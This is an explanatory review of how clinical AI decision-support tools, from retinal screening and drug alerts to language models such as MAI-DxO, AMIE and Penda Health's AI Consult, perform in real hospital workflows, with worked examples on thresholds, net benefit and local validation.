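MASAI also can't show how much of the benefit came from the program's advice to radiologists and how much from the way it divided the work between them. Another screening service would have to copy both to expect the same result. AJMC (2026) notes that the trial covered one round of screening in one country, and that less experienced radiologists might get different results.

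## How does a poor fit with daily work reduce accuracy?

In a reader study, every clinician sees the program's output for every case in time to use it. In a hospital, the advice may not appear, may come too late or may go to someone who can't act on it. When that happens, the patient is no better off than if the program had been wrong.

### From data entry to action

Suppose a program warns doctors when a drug dose is too high for a patient with failing kidneys. It needs the patient's weight and a recent blood result. If nobody has entered the weight, or the laboratory is still processing the blood, the program has to use old data or give no answer. If the doctor writes the prescription at nine and the blood result arrives at eleven, the warning comes after the decision, and it may go to a nurse who can't change the dose. Even if the warning reaches the doctor, it may be the fifteenth that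 morning, and the doctor may close it without reading it.

Published sensitivity usually covers only one of these steps, which is whether the program flags a case once it has usable data. The other steps can matter just as much, as in this invented example of 1,000 patients who all have the condition:

| Step | Share who pass | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The data are complete and good enough to use | 80% | 800 |
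| The program flags the patient | 90% | 720 |
| The right clinician sees the alert in time | 90% | 648 |
| The clinician acts on it | 75% | 486 |

The program has a sensitivity of 90%, but its alerts lead to action for only 49% of the patients (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.486). Raising its sensitivity to 95% would lead to action for 27 more patients per 1,000, while persuading clinicians to act on 85% of the alerts they see, instead of 75%, would lead to action for 65 more.

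A hospital that measures each share separately can multiply them like this only if the losses are independent, meaning that patients lost at one step would have done as well at the next as those who remained. That assumption often fails. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, people whose retinal photographs were unreadable were older than those with successful screening. At their next screening, 62% had no retinopathy, 10% had it, and 28% still had unreadable photographs. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites a 50% rate of significant eye disease among patients with unreadable images.

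The multiplication underestimates the loss if sick patients are more likely to have unusable data. If only 70% of the patients in the example had usable data, the final number would be 425. The loss matters less if the alerts that clinicians miss are mostly for patients they are already treating.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

When Google tried its retinal program in Thailand, the country had about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking images in batches to an ophthalmologist, who usually replied within one or two weeks. The program was more than 90% accurate and could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

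Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. The program, which screened for diabetic retinopathy, rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to refuse poor ones, but the nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the share of rejected images at 8% to 39%, which suggests that conditions varied widely. The program also needed the internet to process each image, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

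Refusing poor images protects the program's accuracy on the images it does read, but it burdens patients and specialists. Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse believed the eye was healthy. Some patients had no car or would have found it hard to take time off work.

Whether a rejected image leads to a missed case therefore depends on whether the patient attends the second appointment. In the invented example, 200 patients had unusable data. If the hospital referred all of them and 60% attended, specialists could find up to 120 more cases, over four times the number gained by raising the program's sensitivity to 95%.

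Beede and colleagues' study explains how a clinic can lose the benefit of an accurate program, but observation and interviews can't establish how many cases it missed. A prospective study by Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured accuracy. It included 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The program gave its result during the visit, and regional retina specialists rechecked each image as a safeguard. A separate panel of retina specialists supplied the reference standard for retinopathy severe enough to threaten sight:

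| | Program | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| PPV | 79.2% | 75.6% |

So the program was about as accurate in ordinary clinics as its developers had led people to expect, and it missed fewer cases than the specialists did. This doesn't contradict Beede and colleagues' findings, because the two studies measured different steps. The prospective study excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph. It also reports that 31.5% of patients received a referral, including people with unreadable images or poor eyesight as well as those with retinopathy.

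Good accuracy also does not show that fewer people went blind. In a comment on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) point out that some expected benefits, such as more patients following up on a referral, remain unproven. They add that patients may have no access to specialist care after a referral. Slow connections and camera problems also had no validated solutions at the time.

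Rejection rates from Thailand may not apply elsewhere. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a drop of about 20% in the proportion of readable images when staff use handheld cameras without dilating the pupils. Human readers also disagree about which images are readable. In the study of variability among eye care providers, readers rejected from 3% to 27% of images.

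### Dismissed alerts

Clinicians who receive many irrelevant warnings tend to start dismissing important ones too, a problem called alert fatigue. Most of the evidence concerns warnings that appear while a doctor is ordering drugs. *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* (Carli, Fahrni and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 17 studies published up to March 2015. It treated positive predictive value as the share of alerts that were clinically relevant. Most values were between 20% and 40%, but they ranged from 1.4% to 83% or more, depending on the type of alert.

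Alerts were more often relevant or correct when they took more of the patient's circumstances into account. In one hospital study, 5.8% of basic alerts were relevant, compared with 17% of advanced ones that used information such as laboratory results. In another study, an alert for low platelets (the blood cells that help clotting) was correct 36% of the time when it was triggered by a single result below a limit, and 83% of the time when it required the count to have fallen by at least half since the previous result. A stricter rule may miss more cases, however, and some of the systems under review already detected as few as 38% of cases.

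Doctors override an alert when they continue with the order despite the warning. Carli and colleagues cite an earlier review that found override rates of 49% to 96%, and a 2013 study in Taiwan in which doctors overrode 91.5% of about 11,000 drug-interaction alerts. These rates come from systems used more than a decade ago, and current rates may be different, but such alerts are still common, so the problem has probably not gone away.

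A high override rate doesn't by itself prove that doctors are missing warnings. If an alert is irrelevant to the patient, overriding it is the correct decision. Suppose doctors receive 1,000 alerts and override 915 of them, the same share as in Taiwan. Even if all 85 alerts they accept are relevant, the number of relevant alerts they override depends on the PPV:

| PPV | Relevant alerts | Fewest relevant alerts overridden |
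|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 0 |
| 20% | 200 | 115 |
| 40% | 400 | 315 |

Every override could be justified if the PPV is 5%, but if it is 40%, doctors must have overridden at least 79% of the relevant alerts. A hospital has to review the patients' records to learn how many overrides were mistakes. Even then, overriding a relevant alert isn't always a mistake, because the doctor may have dealt with the risk in another way, such as by ordering an extra blood test.

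Carli and colleagues reasonably assumed that low PPV explains most overrides, but their review can't test this because they excluded studies of whether physicians followed the alerts. The earlier review also listed causes that more relevant alerts would not fix: poor screen design, lack of time, disagreement with guidelines and doctors' confidence in their own knowledge.

How doctors respond to an alert also depends on their specialty. One of the 17 studies tested an alert for a dangerous fall in platelets caused by the drug heparin. Only 2.3% of its alerts were correct, yet surgeons who received them ordered laboratory tests sooner than doctors in general medicine did. Carli and colleagues suggest that the surgeons were more aware of why platelet counts matter.

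Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by switching some off or, as with sepsis scores, muting repeated ones, but this can remove useful warnings. Carli and colleagues mention a case in which efforts to reduce alert overload removed alerts about the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical activity that some drugs can lengthen dangerously.

### A diagnostic aid in a Beijing hospital

A program that lists possible diagnoses inside the health record avoids some of these problems, because doctors can consult it while they write their notes. *Accuracy and Effects of Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied such a program, which Peking University Third Hospital introduced in November 2018. The hospital had built it from nearly ten years of its own cases and from BMJ Best Practice, a medical reference work.

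The researchers first ran the program on 27,250 records from before it was introduced. Its top suggestion matched the discharge diagnosis in 75.5% of cases, and one of its top three suggestions matched in 87.5%. These figures may be too high because some of the records may have been used to build the program.

They then compared doctors' admission diagnoses with the discharge diagnoses before and after the introduction:

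| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 27,250 | 6,863 |
| Admission and discharge diagnoses agreed | 70.4% | 72.6% |
| Median stay | 7 days | 6 days |

Doctors' agreement rate stayed below the 75.5% that the program's top suggestion had achieved on the earlier records. The rate might have been higher if doctors had copied that suggestion, though the program may have had test results that they lacked at admission.

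A before-and-after comparison can mislead if the outcome was already changing, so the researchers also used an interrupted time series. This method extends the trend from the weeks before the program was introduced and checks whether later results depart from it. Agreement had been falling by about 0.09 percentage points a week, then jumped by an estimated 6.7 points (confidence interval 2.4 to 11.0) when the program was introduced. The jump is larger than the simple before-and-after difference of 2.3 points because it is measured from the low level agreement had reached by then. When the researchers used only records from January 2018 onwards, the jump was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.22).

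The study had no control group of wards without the program, so anything else that changed at about the same time could explain the result. The mix of patients did change. Orthopaedics and general surgery supplied 39% of the records before the program was introduced and 68% afterwards, while haematology's share fell from 12% to 3%. Tao and colleagues adjusted one of their analyses for age and sex, but not for department. Surgical patients may arrive with a clearer diagnosis and go home sooner, so a larger share of them could improve both outcomes even if nobody used the program.

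Agreement can also rise without a gain in accuracy, for instance if a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion at admission and never reconsiders it. Because the program could influence discharge diagnoses, Tao and colleagues tested its accuracy only on earlier records. The same influence makes the later agreement rate hard to interpret. The study is evidence that a hospital can build such a program into daily work across six departments, but only weak evidence that diagnoses became more accurate.

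### Portable imaging outside specialist departments

Newer programs help nurses, family doctors and other non-specialists interpret images from portable devices. In *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, Wadie, Zakher and colleagues (2026) searched four databases in November 2025 and found 20 studies of about 78,000 patients in 15 countries. They excluded papers that only claimed a program would work in such settings. Median sensitivity was 93.6% and median specificity 90.6%.

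None of the 20 studies measured whether patients' health improved. Three reported only technical accuracy, 13 also reported effects on the work (such as time to diagnosis), and four recorded what clinicians did in response. Wadie and colleagues also found a lack of testing across different settings, despite claims that the programs would be useful worldwide. Only six studies confirmed that the program could work without an internet connection, which matters given the experience in Thailand.

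The accuracy figures are uncertain, since 14 of the 20 studies had a high or very high risk of bias. In one of them, staff with no previous ultrasound training used a program to look for blood clots in the deep veins and achieved a sensitivity of 100% after an hour of instruction. But only six of the 53 patients (11.3%) had a clot, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

### Clinicians' skills after routine use

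A program may also affect how well clinicians work when it is switched off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined this at four Polish centres that had introduced a program for spotting polyps in the bowel. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the program was on or off. The researchers counted how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer:

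| | Before the program | Afterwards, program off | Afterwards, program on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Detection without the program fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors had come to rely on the program and were less attentive without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when a program was helping them.

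If the drop is real, some randomised trials of these programs may have exaggerated the benefit, because their doctors may already have become worse at working without help. Within the later period, the program appears to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but even the higher rate is no improvement on the rate before the program was introduced.

However, other changes could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each examination, but the researchers had no data on this. Different patients or more hurried work might also explain why detection was lower than before even with the program on. The average number of advanced adenomas,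 the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who can rely on a program for one task may pay more attention to others, and that this shift is harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the program is off or wrong. They recommend regular practice without the program. In a published reply, three of the study's researchers describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

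A larger study has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without a program, then with one, then without it again. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

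| | Before | With the program | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while using the program. After adjustment for differences between patients and doctors, their results were practically the same before they started using it and after they stopped, so they had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting. Because some of them did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, this result is less certain than the total number of examinations suggests.

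The experienced doctors are the better comparison with Poland. Their detection rate barely changed, but the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland. They also gained nothing from the program while they had it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Norwegian result makes a large, general loss of skill less likely, but it doesn't rule out a loss among doctors who rely heavily on a program.

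## Do large language models close the gap?

Large language models avoid some of the problems that limit older systems in daily work. They can read a clinician's free-text notes, so they depend less on someone filling in the right fields, and the same model can comment on almost any illness. They now often score higher than doctors on written cases, but there is much less evidence that they improve diagnosis for real patients. The main studies in live care tested models from 2024 and 2025.

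### What accuracy means for a language model

A sepsis score uses the same inputs for every patient, but a language model uses whatever someone types, and two doctors may describe the same patient differently. One might write "livedo reticularis", a term that points towards certain diseases, and the other "a purple, red, lacy rash". When Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) prepared test cases for *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, they replaced the first phrase with a description like the second, which made the cases harder. A model's accuracy therefore depends partly on who writes the description.

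The models' answers are open-ended too, so the score depends on which answers count as correct, as it does with older programs that list diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text chat before an appointment and lists possible diagnoses. The final diagnosis, or one very close to it, was first on the list for 56% of 98 patients, in the top three for about 75% and in the top seven for 90%. AUROC usually can't be calculated for such answers, because a list in words doesn't give each patient a score.

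Someone also has to set the thresholds at which a language model raises alerts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Penda sets the thresholds by giving the model written instructions and examples. When early versions raised too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories, Penda made the instructions more lenient.

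Physicians later reviewed a sample of the visits and found a diagnostic error in 46% of those where the last signal about the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. The colours are informative, but a clinician who treats green as an all-clear will miss many errors. New instructions could change all three percentages even if the model stayed the same.

The model may also change. After 50 conversations, Brodeur and colleagues switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were slow. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed. A clinic may therefore use a less capable model than the one with the best published score.

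### Written cases

The most striking recent result on written cases comes from MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which one language model plays five doctors on a panel. One proposes diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the favoured diagnosis, one tracks the cost and one checks the work. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier Microsoft paper, describes the test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or program being tested sees a short summary of each case and must ask a separate model for any further detail.

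Microsoft's AI system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed about 83% of a set of hard cases, compared with about 36% for doctors who were allowed to look things up, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). The results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Revell (2026) notes in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the doctors were generalists.

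In one case, the panel made a diagnosis that GPT-5 missed on its own. The patient kept falling and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 investigated nerve disorders. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums and tooth loss to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

The test is less informative about ordinary patients. All 304 cases were chosen because they are difficult, so the test can't show how often the system would pursue a rare disease in someone with a common one. Doing so would affect cost as well as accuracy. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, Xi (2026) reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. MAI-DxO's cost-monitoring role is meant to limit this problem.

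Published cases raise another difficulty, because a model may have been trained on them and their answers. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, an early study that used publicly available cases, acknowledges this risk but argues that a model that had learned the answers would have scored 100%. However, a model may have memorized only some of the answers. If it has memorized the answers to 30% of the cases and can diagnose 60% of the rest, it will score 72%, which is 12 points higher than it would score on new cases.

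The *New England Journal of Medicine* cases are published too, so memorization may explain part of MAI-DxO's lead over the doctors. It is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because GPT-4 also outscored doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial, which used cases that had never been publicly released.

Written cases also leave out much of a clinician's work, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which findings to include. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it has every important fact, but only 40% of the time when one is missing. If users supply all the important facts only 60% of the time, its accuracy will fall from 90% on complete written cases to 70% in practice (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40%). Microsoft's test is harder than one that provides a complete summary because the system has to ask for the facts, but the answers still come from a finished case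 record, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand the question.

Small changes in the text can alter a model's advice. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes an experiment with real emergency records from two US medical centres. The researchers paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked language models whom to see first. They then changed a single detail. In 221,556 tests, one stigmatising detail moved some high-risk patients down the queue. A risk score calculated only from vital signs and blood results would not have changed.

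### Clinicians using a model on written cases

Goh and colleagues ran the best-known trial of whether doctors diagnose better with a language model. In late 2023, they randomly assigned 50 US physicians to use GPT-4 along with their usual resources, or the usual resources alone. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers:

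| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored two percentage points higher than physicians without it (confidence interval −4 to 8), so access didn't clearly help. But GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without access (confidence interval 2 to 30).

The final diagnosis earned at most two points per case, so these scores are not the share of correct diagnoses. Physicians earned the remaining points by naming other plausible diagnoses, listing evidence for and against each one, and proposing next steps. A model can write this out quickly, while a physician with an hour for six cases may leave out things they know. GPT-4's score is also uncertain because it comes from only three attempts at the six cases.

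Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, whereas 29 of the 50 physicians had never used a large language model or used one less than once a month. The physicians may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. But *Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review, points out that the trial didn't test either explanation.

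A trial of treatment decisions had a better result. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another review from October 2026, reports that GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 physicians by 6.5 points on five written cases (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). The physicians also took about two minutes longer per case. Managing a patient often involves weighing several reasonable options, so a model may help by listing considerations the doctor overlooked.

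*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on 16 skin questions each. The invitation didn't mention that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have. Citations may make this worse if physicians take the presence of a citation as proof that the answer is sound.

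Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model. Their search, up to June 2025, found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies, but the pooled results rest on far fewer:

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of adding the model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | 1.59 times as likely | 0.08 to 32.74 times |
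| Combined score for diagnosis and management | 2 | 4.88 points higher | 0.65 to 9.12 points |
| Time taken | 3 | 0.4 minutes longer | 4.18 minutes shorter to 4.97 longer |

The first result is too uncertain to be useful. The second is statistically significant, but it almost certainly comes from the two GPT-4 trials just described. Combining their differences of 2 and 6.5 points by a standard method gives exactly the review's average and confidence interval. It also gives the review's prediction interval of −31.65 to 41.42 points, which is so wide mainly because there are only two studies. The pooled score therefore summarizes results from 142 physicians using a model from 2023, and is weak evidence about the models available now.

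The review also found that clinicians wrote better documents with a model's help, but about 26% to 36% of these documents contained factual errors. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always do better than it did.

### Live care at Penda Health

Korom and colleagues' study covered 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics in early 2025, although the two groups in its tables total 39,579. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care after three years of training and a one-year internship. The researchers randomly assigned half the clinicians in each clinic to use AI Consult. Independent physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing whether the clinician had the tool.

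The published reductions imply these error rates for the main period, from March to mid-April:

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction | Relative reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

The 16% fall in diagnostic errors means about one fewer error for every 18 visits. In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the software recorded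 alerts but didn't show them to clinicians.

Penda also had to change when the tool ran. Penda first tried checking the notes only when a patient was sent to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to reverse it. The final version checks each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moves on to the next, and usually responds in under three seconds.

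The study's main weakness is that physicians judged the notes rather than the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to record more, and a fuller note can make the same diagnosis look better justified. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where this effect is most likely to matter. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a diagnosis was wrong (their agreement was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But random disagreement would tend to hide a real benefit rather than create a false one. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

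Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

A later randomised trial in the same network measured patient outcomes more carefully. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which still used GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care or having a missed diagnosis.

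Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic, for example, had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI Consult group. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

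The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, because its sample size was based on the assumption that the tool would halve the failure rate. Treatment failure is also rare in these clinics. Physicians in the earlier study found diagnostic errors in about a third of visits, so most such errors probably don't lead to treatment failure within two weeks. Some may cause harm later, and others may not matter because the illness gets better anyway.

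As in the earlier study, experts rated the notes more highly when clinicians had the tool, with 74% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis. But clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the ratings partly measure the model's writing. The trial found no clear improvement for specific conditions. With the tool, clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults and malnutrition in 38% of the young children they assessed for it. Without the tool, the figures were 5.5% and 36%.

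The advice was usually good. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The experts thought clinicians had justifiably decided whether to follow the advice in only 28% of the cases.

The control group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended and reassigned clinicians to groups, so some controls had probably used AI Consult until that week. In the earlier study, users made fewer mistakes over time even before an alert appeared. The share of their visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%. If that learning lasted, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

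Individual patients can still benefit. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credits AI Consult with helping her detect an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. The model could prompt her to check the infant's heart, but she had to hear the sign of the defect herself, through her stethoscope.

### Interviews with real patients

AMIE collects information from patients itself, so testing it in a clinic also tests whether it asks the right questions. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, 100 patients at a Boston primary care clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. Reviewers who didn't know which plans were AMIE's rated its lists of diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

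The comparison between AMIE and the doctors is not fully independent, because the doctors received AMIE's list before the appointment. As at the Beijing hospital, the program's suggestions may also have influenced the final diagnoses. This risk is greatest for the 52 of 98 patients whose diagnosis no test confirmed.

The patients were also easier to interview than many others would be. They had to speak English as their primary language and use a computer rather than a phone, and the study excluded mental health problems and known pregnancy. They tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent patients. Two people had to leave the study during the chat because their real concern differed from the reason recorded for their visit and was one the study excluded. A written case based on the recorded reason would not have included that concern.

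Studies like these are still unusual. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* that rigorous, patient-centred evidence remains scarce. *Large Language Model Evidence Gaps in Clinical Medicine* (2026) reports that of 4,609 studies published from 2022 to 2025, 22.7% used real patient data and 19 were prospective randomised trials.

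Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better and regard their result as a benchmark for one model version at one time. MAI-DxO's results make that expectation reasonable, but they don't show how much of the improvement would benefit patients. Microsoft plans to have real patients use the system at a US medical centre.

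## What should be checked before a hospital relies on a system?

A published accuracy figure poorly predicts how a system will perform at any one hospital, so a hospital has to find out how the system performs on its own patients. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks. Reading the vendor's documents may take an afternoon, a silent run takes weeks or months, and a controlled introduction takes longer.

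### Matching the patients and the purpose

Two sepsis products on the US market have different uses. FDA (2024) authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore to make a single prediction, and only for patients whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. FDA (2026) cleared Bayesian Health's Sepsis Flagging Device in April to monitor adult emergency and hospital patients continuously, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. A hospital that ran ImmunoScore on every admission would be using it outside its authorised purpose, and more of its warnings would probably be false because sepsis is rarer in that wider group.

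The vendor's documents should also list the patient groups the product has not been tested on. For the Bayesian device, these include maternity patients and anyone who has had surgery in the past 90 minutes.

The hospital should write down who will receive each alert and what that person will do. These decisions determine whether it needs accuracy figures per patient or per alert.

### A silent run on local patients

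*AI as an intervention*, a paper on developing and testing medical AI, recommends running silent trials before randomised trials, which are expensive. A silent trial is also the last chance to measure accuracy before alerts start to influence the recorded outcomes.

For each alert, the hospital should record the time, any missing inputs, and when a doctor first ordered treatment or a relevant test. Comparing the two times keeps the hospital from counting alerts that came after the doctor's order as early warnings.

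Someone also has to establish which patients had the condition, including among those the system didn't flag. A hospital could copy the method used in the study behind the Bayesian clearance. A computer first excluded hospital stays with no sign of infection and related organ damage, and physicians judged the rest. Physicians also reviewed a sample of the excluded stays to check for missed cases.

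### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a hospital admits 50 patients a day and runs a sepsis program silently for 20 days. Of the 1,000 patients, 40 (4%) develop sepsis. The program gives at most one alert per patient, and the hospital compares two thresholds:

| | Alert at 5% risk | Alert at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 200 | 70 |
| Alerts per day | 10 | 3.5 |
| True alerts | 32 | 20 |
| False alerts | 168 | 50 |
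| Missed cases | 8 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| PPV | 16% | 29% |

The lower threshold finds 12 more cases and produces 118 more false alerts, or about ten for each extra case. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how many alerts staff can handle. If nurses can review only six alerts a day and take them in order of arrival, they will reach 60% of the alerts at the lower threshold and see about 19 of the 32 true ones. The higher threshold produces few enough alerts for nurses to review them all, so they would see all 20 true ones. Nurses could find more cases at the lower threshold by reviewing the alerts with the highest scores first.

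A threshold from another hospital is only a starting point, as the differing local thresholds for the second Epic sepsis model showed.

### Calculating net benefit

Net benefit, the measure that Van Calster and colleagues recommend, puts found cases and false alerts on one scale:

Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × (t / (1 − t))

Here n is the number of patients and t is the risk threshold. The last factor is the weight given to a false alert relative to a true one. A hospital that acts at a risk of 5% accepts up to 19 false alerts for each true one, so the weight is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. At 15%, it is 0.15/0.85, or about 1/5.7.

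- At 5%: 0.032 − 0.168 × 0.0526 = 0.0232
- At 15%: 0.020 − 0.050 × 0.1765 = 0.0112

A net benefit of 0.0232 is equivalent to finding 23 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alerts. Giving no alerts has a net benefit of 0, and flagging every patient has a net benefit of −0.011 at the first threshold and −0.129 at the second, so the program is better than either alternative at both.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the 5% threshold is twice as good, because the two results use different prices for a false alert. A fair comparison uses the same price for both:

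| Price of a false alert | Net benefit, alert at 5% | Net benefit, alert at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/19 of a found case | 0.0232 | 0.0174 |
| 1/5.7 of a found case | 0.0024 | 0.0112 |

The lower threshold is better if the hospital would accept at least ten false alerts to find one extra case; otherwise, the higher one is better. Clinicians should decide how many false alerts are acceptable before they see the results. Net benefit doesn't account for staff capacity, and it counts an alert in full even if doctors are already treating the patient.

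### Calibration, subgroups and the number of cases

A 5% threshold corresponds to a 5% chance of sepsis only if the predicted risks are accurate. In the example, 130 patients had a predicted risk between 5% and 15%, so about 7 to 20 of them should have developed sepsis, and 12 did. If 35 had, the program would be underestimating risk, and the hospital would need to recalibrate it before choosing a threshold.

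The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of patients who have the disease, which is usually far smaller than the number tested. Suppose the program finds 80% of cases in the silent run:

| Patients with sepsis | Found | 95% confidence interval | Admissions needed at 4% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% | 500 |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% | 5,000 |

With 20 cases, the hospital can recognise a program that misses most patients, but it can't tell a mediocre one from an excellent one. The 20-day run above had 40 cases, which gives an interval from 64% to 91%. At that rate, collecting 200 cases would take about 100 days. The hospital can estimate specificity much sooner, because most patients don't have sepsis.

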